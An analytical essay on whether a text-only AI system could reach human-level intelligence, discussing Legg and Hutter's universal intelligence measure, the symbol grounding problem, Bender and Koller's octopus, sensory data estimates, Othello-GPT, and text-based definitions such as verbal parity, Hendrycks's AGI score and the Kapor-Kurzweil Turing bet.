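The result is much weaker for an agent that is very good but not perfect. With a translator of only 10 bits, the overall shortfall can be up to 1,024 times the shortfall in text, and a realistic translator would be far longer. Legg and Hutter face a similar problem with their reference computer. Switching to another computer adds at most a constant to $K$, which they expect to be small for reasonable choices, but they admit that the switch can change which of two agents ranks higher.

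There are also doubts about the measure itself. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the measure's value in the limit, which makes practical testing difficult. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The encoding argument depends on Occam's razor, because weighting tasks by simplicity guarantees that a text version gets at least a fixed fraction of the original's weight. If the weights instead reflected how often people need a task done, the text version of driving a car might get no weight.

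### The cost of spelling out a picture

The formula also doesn't account for time or bandwidth. A single percept can be as large as the designer likes, and the environment waits for the agent's reply however long it takes.

A colour photograph of 600 by 600 pixels has 360,000 pixels, and each one takes three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. If every number takes one token, the picture needs 1.08 million tokens, or 2.16 million if each number also needs a comma or space with its own token. A black-and-white photograph with one number per pixel would need between 360,000 and 720,000. The exact figures depend on the tokenizer.

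A commenter under Philosophy Bear's essay was impressed by a context window of 50,000 tokens, which he put at half a short novel. At that rate, the numbers in the colour photograph would fill eleven short novels, not counting the commas between them. Context windows have grown since then, but a person reading out one pixel per second would need 100 hours for a picture that most people take in at a glance. Video at 25 pictures per second would produce 27 million numbers every second. In the formal version of a traffic scene, the other cars do not move until the agent has read all the numbers.

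More compact encodings make the list shorter, and a caption reduces it to a few words. But a caption such as "a red car at a junction" leaves out almost everything in the picture, and someone who can see has to write the caption. Similarly, a text model could solve the maze that Philosophy Bear mentions only if someone described it, and that person would already have done part of the work of solving it.

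Legg and Hutter would reject this objection as a point about intelligence, though they regard efficiency as an important goal for AI research. They consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to put resource limits into the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. To turn the definition into a test, they suggest replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts a program's running time. This would not help much here, because it counts how long the environment takes to run, while the difficulty with the photograph is how long the agent takes to read it. One of the two measures they suggest, from Leonid Levin, adds only the logarithm of the running time, so a text version that ran a thousand times slower would measure only about ten bits higher.

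This view is reasonable as a definition of intelligence, but speed matters more to someone choosing what to build, because a system that needs hours to read one picture is useless for driving.

An even larger gap separates the formal argument from the text-only target. The argument requires mastery of every text environment, including those in which the text is a list of 360,000 pixels. Nobody can recognise a face from such a list, so a system could match everything people can do with text, and thus reach the text-only target, without this ability. Human ability depends heavily on the form in which information arrives. Legg and Hutter similarly note that much of the human brain is set up to handle input from the senses, and they wonder whether people would score all that highly on their measure.

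### Helen Keller

The comparison with Keller is the most persuasive part of Philosophy Bear's essay. It refutes the common assumption that general intelligence requires sight or hearing, since a definition with that requirement would exclude her. Someone could reply that a test for machines need not suit people. For example, an employer may want a machine that can read X-rays without thinking any less of blind doctors. But the employer wants sight because it makes the machine more useful, which is no reason to deny that a machine without sight is intelligent.

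However, Keller had a great deal that a text-trained model lacks. She could see and hear until an illness at 19 months, and afterwards she still had touch, taste, smell and a body that could move around. She learned the word "water" when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled it into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. Philosophy Bear acknowledges part of this difference when he says that Keller could find her way through a maze. Her case shows that a person can do without sight and hearing after infancy, but not that a mind can develop without any senses.

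Turing used Helen Keller as an example in support of his child machine. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* summarises his view as being that education does not require the usual senses as long as communication runs in both directions. Keller could communicate both ways because she could spell questions back into Sullivan's hand. A language model that learns by predicting existing text cannot ask the people who wrote it questions, although it can ask its users questions once deployed.

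Philosophy Bear considers requiring at least one sense for general intelligence and calls that requirement arbitrary. It would be arbitrary if perception were only another ability to test, but not if people need some sense to learn what words mean. Helen Keller's case cannot settle whether they do, because she had three senses.

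## The view that text alone is not enough

Many researchers think a language model misses something by learning words only from text. Helen Keller, for example, learned the word "water" with water running over her hand. Some of these researchers say that a model trained only on text doesn't understand what it writes. Others predict that it will fail at tasks people can do in writing. Anyone aiming for text-only intelligence could accept a lack of understanding, since a model without it may still draft a good contract. Failure at written tasks is more serious because it would make the target unattainable.

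### The Chinese dictionary

In 1990, Stevan Harnad gave the worry its usual name, the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries, so she never connects a word to the thing it refers to. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise Harnad's answer, which was that symbols need a base in the senses and build up from there. The base need not cover every word, since someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

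*Language writ large*, a 2025 article written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, argues that language models completely lack the grounding that lets people connect words to things. But it acknowledges that their output is often indistinguishable from a person's, and suggests that regularities in language that show up at very large scale may explain some of its coherence.

Xie and Alanwar compare language to a community's shared codebook. A word is an index into the book, and each person's senses supply the entry's contents. Text holds the indexes and the relations among them. A model trained on text can therefore learn which entries resemble each other and how they combine, but it can only infer an entry's contents from neighbouring entries.

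People don't attach exactly the same meanings to words either. In a study that Xie and Alanwar cite, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others meant the same thing. Presumably they can still understand each other when they talk about penguins.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. By form they mean anything observable, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

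$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent, whatever the speaker is trying to get across or bring about. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window. A second relation, $C \subseteq E \times S$, links each expression to its conventional meaning $s$, the part that stays the same from one use to the next. A training set of text contains only the $e$'s, and Bender and Koller claim that nobody could recover $M$ or $C$ from those.

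"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this view with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and treats them as more or less interchangeable. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

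At first this works, because A and B mostly exchange small talk, and a reply to small talk only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but it recalls that B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied, though only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O doesn't know what "bear" or "sticks" refer to, so it has nothing useful to send. It would fail the Turing test here if A had time to notice. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same question.

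The bear example is the one that matters for the text-only target, because it is the only one in which O produces bad text. O has two handicaps there: it has no contact with the islands, and it has read only two people's chat. A language model has only the first, because its training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and how people have made weapons. Bender and Koller reply that more text is still only form, and that a system trained on form alone would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They don't say how sensitive the test must be, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

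On an ordinary reading, the view that text alone is not enough looks less plausible than it once did. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that models converse fluently on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Several of the leading models have also learned from images, so their success is not clean evidence about text. Still, it is hard to believe that a chatbot needs pictures to give sensible advice about a bear.

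In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs. The meaning of a program here is the mapping from its inputs to its outputs, which the training data doesn't include. This is a cleaner case than the octopus, since there is little dispute about what a program means. It is also less realistic, because real models are trained on tutorials, error messages and worked examples as well as code. That material is also form, but much of it describes what the code does.

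In 2020, experiments also supported Bender and Koller's view. BERT, a Google language model, had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When other researchers added versions of the questions with one piece negated, its score dropped to chance. BERT had apparently been relying on particular words in the answers. Such tests are still a good check on any model, but a model with a camera can also learn the kind of shortcut they reveal.

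### Borrowed meaning

Several philosophers think a model's words can refer to things the model has never perceived. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1975 that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses the word "elm" correctly, because other members of the community can tell them apart. Saul Kripke described a name as passing along a chain of speakers that starts when someone first names the thing. As Millière and Buckner explain, Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models, whose training text comes from people who belong to such chains. The usual objection is that Kripke's speakers must intend to use the name as the last person did, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Some defenders answer that the model is designed to reproduce existing usage, and that this design can substitute for the intention.

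Others play down reference. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. People understand "justice" without an object to point at, and they understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine exists. This account works well for justice but less well for the smell of vinegar, because the smell's relations to other concepts leave out most of what people know about it.

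Recent papers are still divided. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. It argues that they start from text that already has meaning because people with bodies and commitments wrote it, and that they can lose some of that meaning when they make things up but cannot add to it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes seriously the opposite idea, that grounding requires only the right patterns of words occurring together, caused in the right way. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) regards the sceptical view as more widely accepted, but its argument does not depend on either view because it allows grounding to come from the text itself or from labels that someone attaches.

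These positions lead to nearly the same predictions about written work, since a model that borrows its meanings could write the same letter as a model that has its own. Xie and Alanwar describe a formal result by Merrill and colleagues that sets a more practical limit. If a language is transparent enough, a learner can imitate its meanings from the assertions people make in it. When the same expression can take different values in different contexts, this can become impossible for any computer. For example, whether "It's cold in here" is true depends on a room that the reader of a transcript may know nothing about. A person reading the transcript doesn't know the room either, so the result puts a text-only system at a disadvantage to people only where their experience lets them fill in context that nobody wrote down.

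Developers also train chatbots on which answers people prefer, a step that Bender and Koller's argument leaves out. Millière and Mollo argue that this step matters because people prefer accurate answers, so the training favours internal states that track the world as well as words. On this view, a model does not need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having them would not be enough. But the people who rate the answers perceive the world, so some perception enters the training through their ratings.

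### How much data a child sees

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, has long argued that text contains too little information. He compares a language model with a small child, who has taken in an enormous amount of data through the eyes without reading anything.

The comparison is easy to redo. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, or 58 million seconds. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that one human retina sends the brain roughly $10^7$ bits per second. The total is then

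$$10^7 \times 5.8 \times 10^7 = 5.8 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits},$$

which is about 72 trillion bytes, or 72 terabytes. An English word with its space takes about six bytes. According to Millière and Buckner, the training text of a language model often runs to trillions of words. A model that has read one trillion words has received 6 terabytes, a twelfth of what the child has seen. A model that has read 12 trillion has received the same amount as the child. The estimates of sensory data are accurate only to about a factor of ten, so the comparison could come out either way.

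The total also depends heavily on where one measures along the path from eye to action. Xie and Alanwar collect estimates for several points, which give very different totals for the same 58 million seconds.

| What is measured | Bits per second | Total by age four | Equivalent in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input to the senses | $10^9$ | 7,200 terabytes | 1,200 trillion words |
| Output of one retina | $10^7$ | 72 terabytes | 12 trillion words |
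| Conscious processing, at most | 40 | 290 megabytes | 48 million words |
| Behaviour | 10 | 72 megabytes | 12 million words |

Most of what reaches the eye is repetition, so a child who looks at a wall for a minute learns little more than in the first second. LeCun's argument depends on how much the child learns from the data, and none of these figures measure that.

Blindness is hard to reconcile with the argument from quantity. An older set of estimates, also in Xie and Alanwar, gives vision $10^7$ bits per second, touch $10^6$, hearing and smell $10^5$ each, and taste $10^3$. By those figures, a child born blind loses almost 90% of the usual sensory data, but nobody thinks the child loses close to 90% of their intelligence. If intelligence requires perception, a modest amount of perception must contribute a lot to it.

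LeCun has a better argument in the opposite comparison, which is that people learn language from far fewer words than models do. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, a thousand to a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model. The senses are an obvious possible explanation, along with whatever evolution built into the brain. This is evidence that text is a slow way to learn, but it doesn't follow that text runs out before a model reaches human level, because the model does get trillions of words.

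### Whether a machine can master dialogue

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can reproduce it. They conclude that AGI is impossible because, in their view, anything with general intelligence must be able to hold a conversation. Their claim about dialogue would rule out text-only intelligence even more directly, because conversation by letter or chat is a text task. They accept that machines can be useful in very restricted conversations, such as booking travel.

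They see three obstacles. First, no known type of mathematical model applies to dialogue, partly because dialogue lacks the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends on more than the present state. Second, conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data to learn from. Recorded interviews are too stylised, and recordings of people talking to Siri show only how people talk to machines. Third, much of what people mean in a conversation is implicit, and the words alone do not reveal it.

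The Markov property is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a language model predicts from all the text so far. The whole history serves as the present state, so the next remark in a conversation can depend on something said an hour ago. The claim about data was a forecast, and models trained on general text have since gone much further than Landgrebe and Smith expected.

Their point about what is implicit is stronger, since it is the grounding problem again in a social setting. They describe speech as a bodily activity in which people constantly adjust to the listener's face and gestures. In a typed exchange neither side can see a face, so the machine's disadvantage is smaller, but it remains because the human reader remembers many faces and can guess what expression goes with a curt reply.

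Landgrebe and Smith later expanded their argument into a book, and William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, replied to it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes the claim that no method known today can model a complex system from the stronger claim that no method ever could. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim but argue only for the weaker one. He contrasts their argument with the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do this in every case. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof, and they appeal to the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg to support their claim that the necessary mathematics will never arrive.

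Rapaport also thinks they ask too much. They complain that a machine might ask a routine question when someone is crying for help, or miss a pun, and he points out that people do these things too. He compares them to someone who says nobody can get to the moon because no ladder is long enough. They have since denied requiring perfection, and say that mathematics cannot reproduce human intelligence at any level of exactness.

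Rapaport grants that ChatGPT arguably produces appropriate responses in any given conversation, but he denies that it understands what it is saying. For someone who wants a text-only system, his point about appropriate responses matters more than his point about understanding.

### Specialising by task

LeCun favours replacing AGI as the target over adding pictures to language models and continuing to pursue it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead. This is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure of progress is how quickly a system learns something new.

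Emmert-Streib wants one system that covers every subject in a single medium, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that specialize in particular tasks and use whatever media those tasks require. A system for diagnosing lung disease would get X-rays and recordings of coughs, while one for drafting contracts might need only text.

Some proponents of this view start from the claim that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen is by many accounts the best chess player in history, yet an easily written program can beat him. They argue that humans feel general because humans cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The reply was that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

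The case for specialists rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument about resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy equally among $N$ tasks, each gets $1/N$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows. But this argument assumes the tasks have nothing in common, and they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they don't. Written tasks share a language and a large stock of facts, so text may be one of the better places to be a generalist. Their best example of a specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and would probably gain little from learning an unrelated task such as doing laundry.

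Those who argue that language alone is not sufficient for intelligence cite Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A text-only system fails because it isn't designed to do physical tasks, so the test doesn't measure how well it would write.

They have a more relevant objection to the way language models generate text. LeCun has argued that if each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

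$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n .$$

Under LeCun's formula, a model with a 1% error rate per token gets a 100-token answer right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer right about four times in 100,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the answer. In practice, a model can detect and correct mistakes. Millière and Buckner report that models increasingly solve competition problems in mathematics that require valid step-by-step proofs. To get a 1,000-token proof right even half the time under the formula, a model would need an error rate of about 0.07%. Error rates could be that low, but more plausibly, many errors do not ruin the answer.

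LeCun and his co-authors prefer systems built around a world model, an internal model of a situation that the system can use to try out actions before taking them. Such a system would predict a compact description of what happens next rather than individual words or pixels. They think this would help it learn new tasks quickly, but they report no experiment of their own comparing it with a text-trained model. They also do not specify which tasks count as useful.

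The argument for specialising counts against the text-only target almost as much as against AGI. The ability to do any intellectual task from text covers law, medicine, chess and poetry, which is far broader than specialising in one task at a time.

### Smells, colours and board games

Experiments can partly test whether text is enough. *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, from 2023, describes one approach, which is to give text-only and grounded systems the same purely written tasks and compare their performance. If they perform equally well, grounding matters little for those tasks.

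The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), Xu's team asked four models to rate about 4,000 words and compared the answers with existing ratings by people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

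For eleven of the ratings, a model rated how strongly a word was associated with a sense (sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste or sensations inside the body) or with movement of a part of the body (the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, or the torso). The other seven covered properties such as how pleasant or arousing a word is, how large the thing it names is, and how concrete or easy to imagine it is. The researchers examined each rating separately and also checked whether the models grouped words as people do, for instance by placing two strong-smelling things close together.

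With both methods, the models agreed most with people on properties that didn't directly involve the senses or movement, less on the senses, and least on movement. The models that had learned from images did better on ratings related to vision, especially how concrete a thing is and how easy it is to imagine.

This supports the view that text leaves gaps, and the largest gap is where Harnad would expect it. The benefit of images is harder to interpret because GPT-4 and Gemini were newer than GPT-3.5 and PaLM and differed in more than their exposure to pictures. The study also classed the two ratings that improved most clearly, concreteness and ease of imagining, as not directly involving the senses. All four models were already old when the study came out.

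Other work suggests that models can acquire the missing knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that models performed substantially better after researchers trained them further on some of the human ratings. The ratings are numbers, so a system can learn from them without sense organs. The models may have lacked a kind of text that people seldom write, such as a record of how much a doorknob involves the hand.

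Colour is the classic test of what language can teach, because blind people can't learn it by touch. According to Xie and Alanwar, people born blind agree with sighted people about most aspects of how animals look, and differ mainly on colour. Language models seem to do rather well on colour. Ciaccio and Rinaldi note that models can reproduce people's associations between colours and adjectives, and Xie and Alanwar report that the colour terms that models produce divide up the range of colours about as efficiently as human languages do. These results show that text contains a good deal of information about colour, but not that a model knows more about it than a blind person, because they use different measures from the one used with blind people.

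*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* also cites 2024 work by Gurnee and Tegmark as evidence that models learn relations in space and time. More generally, as vision models and language models get larger, the similarities they represent between things match more closely. One would expect this if text preserves many of the relations among things but loses the things themselves.

An older experiment with the board game Othello went further by looking inside a model. In 2023, researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on written lists of moves. Millière and Buckner use the experiment to illustrate two tests of whether a model represents something. The first is whether the model contains the information. A simple program called a probe could identify what was on each square of the board from the model's internal numbers. The second is whether the model uses the information.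 When the researchers changed those numbers to flip the piece on one square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

A model trained on strings can learn to represent what the strings describe, as models trained on lists of Othello moves do with the board. This refutes the claim that such a model can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves determines the position of every piece, whereas a letter about a kitchen leaves out nearly everything in the room.

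Later studies, from 2024, concluded that Othello-GPT worked out the state of the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single consistent method. These heuristics are many separate local rules that sometimes contradict one another but give the right answer on average. There is no evidence that the model plays out possible moves in advance. This supports LeCun's complaint that predicting the next token does not reliably produce a coherent world model, although one small model of a board game is weak evidence about a system trained on trillions of words.

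### Whether pictures close the gaps

If text leaves these gaps, adding other senses can in principle fill them. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, traced how models connect words to information about their surroundings. The connection formed mainly in the middle layers, where parts of the network gather that information and use it to predict the next word. It appeared in Transformers, the usual design for language models, and in one newer design, but not in an older type of network that reads in one direction. However, the model still has to get this information from somewhere, and the finding does not show that ordinary text can supply it.

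Giving a model pictures doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Xie and Alanwar showed six vision-language models images and text that conflicted. An ideal observer would trust the image more as it becomes clearer. The models shifted in the right direction, but only by 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, and many of their answers copied the text.

One robot control program had the opposite problem of ignoring its written instructions when the layout of a scene already indicated the task. It carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials where only the instruction identified it, but never did so when the instruction was swapped for one that didn't match the layout. A second program, from another family, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither task in 42%. Although both programs had a camera and a robot body, neither had reliably connected words to what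 was in front of it.

These results weaken the case for abandoning text, because a multimodal system can have its own version of the grounding problem. But text-only systems still have gaps, and some of them affect tasks answered in text. The ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, for example, were written answers to written questions. Rating how much a word involves the leg is rarely useful in itself, but ordinary writing often draws on the same knowledge. A physiotherapist writing out exercises for a patient has to know which movements will hurt, and a cookery writer has to know how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough.

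A lack of sensory experience should make little difference to work on a contract or a proof, because almost everything that matters is already in writing. It matters more for a task like kneading dough. Thousands of people have described how dough should feel, and a text-only model that has read them all may give better advice than most cooks. But when two descriptions conflict, the model can't make some dough to check them, as a cook can, so it has to ask someone.

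## How existing definitions and forecasts treat text

Published definitions of machine intelligence differ in how much they require beyond text. Some require only typed answers, others count skill with pictures and sound towards a score, and one requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Forecasters have predicted when several of these definitions will be met. But the definitions also differ in how well a system has to perform and whom it has to outperform, so the gaps between the predicted dates alone don't show how much sooner a text-only target would be reached.

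### Verbal parity

The definition closest to the text-only target is verbal parity, which has two versions. The earlier one, in *Verbal parity*, requires a machine to respond to any written input with an appropriate written output, "as well as a human". The author sees two faults in this definition. People vary enormously in how well they respond, so it isn't clear which human the machine has to match. Some questions are also unfair. Presumably only Tom Cruise knows what is in his pocket right now, so even a vastly superhuman machine could not answer that question as well as he can.

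The later version requires the machine to do better than 95% of English speakers at any task presented in English. The author wants this to rule out questions like the one about the pocket, along with unreasonable demands such as poetry worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Taken literally, the definition fails on tasks that almost nobody or almost everybody can do. Almost nobody knows what is in the pocket, so a machine that says it doesn't know only ties with nearly everyone. If 99% of English speakers can add 2 and 2, no machine can do better than 95% of them. Replacing "better than" with "at least as well as" would fix both cases. The later version also drops the requirement that the output be written, so "make me a cup of coffee" arguably counts as a task presented in English, though written answers are clearly still intended.

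The choice of English speakers as the comparison group matters more, because it sets a low standard for specialised work. Roughly one person in 250 in the United States is a lawyer, so someone who reviews contracts better than 95% of the population may have no legal training. A machine at that level would be a poor substitute for a lawyer. The definition also requires more breadth than any person has. No human could reach verbal parity, because nobody is in the top 5% at tax law, chess problems, crossword clues and letters of condolence all at once.

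The author gives four reasons for trying to forecast when verbal parity will arrive: it matters a great deal for predictions about AI in general; being able to talk to a machine changes how people see it; the economic, social and political disruption would be enormous, for good and ill; and verbal parity is more concrete than AGI, so it is easier to predict. But the author admits that even the later version is "far too vague a thing to measure", and asks readers to suggest specific tasks close to it that a forecasting site could use. Many standard tests are unsuitable because they involve a few thousand tokens at most, far fewer than the lawyer who spends six months on a case reads and writes.

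### The text share of an AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a definition that is easier to measure. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of ability tests. They divide the abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each. Three cover what a person has learned (general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing), and a fourth covers reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Three more cover working memory (holding information in mind briefly), long-term storage of new information, and retrieval of what is stored. The rest are vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI under their definition. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

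The test descriptions usually specify the kind of input, so a text-only system's maximum score can be calculated. It would lose all 10 points for vision, all 10 for hearing, and the 8 of 10 working memory points that are not for text, leaving a maximum of 72. Removing those 28 points lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to 45 and leaves GPT-4's at 27.

GPT-5 is 43 points short of AGI on the full scale and 27 points short on the text scale, so the text limit removes 16 of the missing points. That is a minimum, because the appendices contain smaller items in other domains that also need pictures or sound. Two of the 4 points for induction, the ability to work out a hidden rule, are for puzzles presented as images. Recalling a film, reproducing a diagram, naming objects in a slideshow, drawing quickly and using a mouse are worth one point each. Excluding these 7 points lowers the maximum text score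 from 72 to 65. Excluding another 3 points, for items that mostly involve faces, voices, pictures or music, lowers it to 62.

| Items removed | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 27 | 57 | 43 |
| Vision, hearing and non-text working memory | 72 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Also image puzzles, films, diagrams, naming, drawing and mouse use | 65 | 27 | 45 | 20 |
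| Also items that mostly involve faces, voices, pictures or music | 62 | 27 | 45 | 17 |

The last two rows assume that GPT-5 earned its points for induction and culture on the text items, which is likely but not certain. If so, limiting the scope to text removes between 16 and 26 of the 43 missing points, or 37% to 60% of the gap.

This is more than Emmert-Streib's argument about robots would suggest, since the definition had already left out bodies. But GPT-5 still lacks 27 of the 72 points: 10 for long-term memory storage, 7 for speed, 6 for retrieving what it knows, 3 for reasoning and 1 for culture. Storage is the only domain in which it has no points, and much of the storage test is pure text. In one item, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, has to answer questions about the plot in a new session without searching for the answers.

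Developers can work around this weakness by putting everything the system might need into its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks, such as the lawyer's.

The speed items are a less serious obstacle. Most of them allow text, pictures or sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 was slow with pictures and sound. If an evaluator used only the written versions, GPT-5 might gain points without any new ability. The written tasks include finding the one character that differs between two strings and picking the larger of two numbers.

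Points are also a poor measure of effort. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Equal weights don't mean that 10 points for memory take as much work as 10 points for hearing. If memory needed ten more years of research and hearing only one, a text-only system would arrive no sooner than full AGI, because both need memory.

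A system could also score all 72 points without reaching the text-only target. The standard is a well-educated adult, but the knowledge tests cover only some subjects. A system gets full marks for science by earning the top grade on American advanced high-school exams in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it could score all 72 points and know no biology. Emmert-Streib's definition requires much more.

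### Averages that punish a zero

Adding up points lets a system make up for a failure in one domain with success in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects this on the grounds that the weakest part of a complex system limits the whole. He replaces the ordinary average of the domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with a family of averages,

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}.$$

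With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. Uneven scores reduce the result more when $p$ is lower. A system that scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another has an ordinary average of 62.5, a geometric mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 40. If either score is zero, the geometric and harmonic means are both zero.

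Fourati's final measure is the average of $\text{AGI}_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 out of 100 and GPT-5 gets 24, mainly because of the zero for memory storage. (The figures depend slightly on a technical choice. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from collapsing, which is why GPT-5's geometric mean comes out as 16 instead of 0.)

The formula lowers a text-only system's score even more than GPT-5's. A system with full marks in seven domains, 2 of the 10 points for working memory, and none for vision or hearing would have an ordinary average of 72. On Fourati's measure it would get about 25, almost the same as GPT-5, although it would have a perfect memory, never make up facts, and do everything else on the text scale as well as the definition requires.

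Whether this result is fair depends on whether sight and hearing limit the other abilities. Fourati thinks a system that fails completely at perception cannot be general. His best evidence concerns abilities such as working memory, which limits how well people reason, and long-term memory could plausibly limit a machine in the same way. The case is much weaker for hearing. A deaf and blind adult would also score zero in two domains and very badly overall, which was Philosophy Bear's point about Helen Keller. The formula works with any list of domains. If vision, hearing and the non-text parts of working memory were removed from the list, the same text-only system would score 100, while GPT-5 would still score zero for memory.

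### Percentiles and a typed bet

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by how many people they outperform. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. To count as general, a system has to reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

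The levels compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so they are more demanding than they look beside verbal parity. For work on a contract, the median skilled adult is an ordinary lawyer. That is a higher standard than the 95th percentile of English speakers, because someone at that percentile may never have studied law.

*Levels of AGI* does not require a system to have a body, so a text-only system is not excluded for lacking one. It can't do some non-physical tasks, such as interpreting a photograph, but the scheme only requires a system to reach a given level on most cognitive tasks. A text-only system could therefore qualify if enough of the tasks were written. Morris and colleagues do not fix a list of tasks, so whoever applies the scheme has to decide which ones count.

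In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000, to go to charity, on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks one will, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor thinks none will. The judges communicate with the machine and with human contestants through instant messages, so the test is conducted entirely in text. Kapor's reasons resemble those of the grounding theorists. He argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that what they learn from books builds on that experience.

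*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), published on Kurzweil's website, sets much stricter rules than Turing's five-minute test. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and also do well when the judges rank all four contestants by how human they seem.

The test in Kurzweil's bet restricts the channel to text, but it measures imitation rather than ability. A machine that multiplies large numbers instantly would reveal that it isn't human, so it has to hide some of what it can do. It also needs a convincing life story, which doesn't help it draft a contract. And because the conversation lasts two hours, the test leaves out any task that takes a week. A text-only system could be superb at written work and still fail the test, or pass it and be unable to manage a long legal case.

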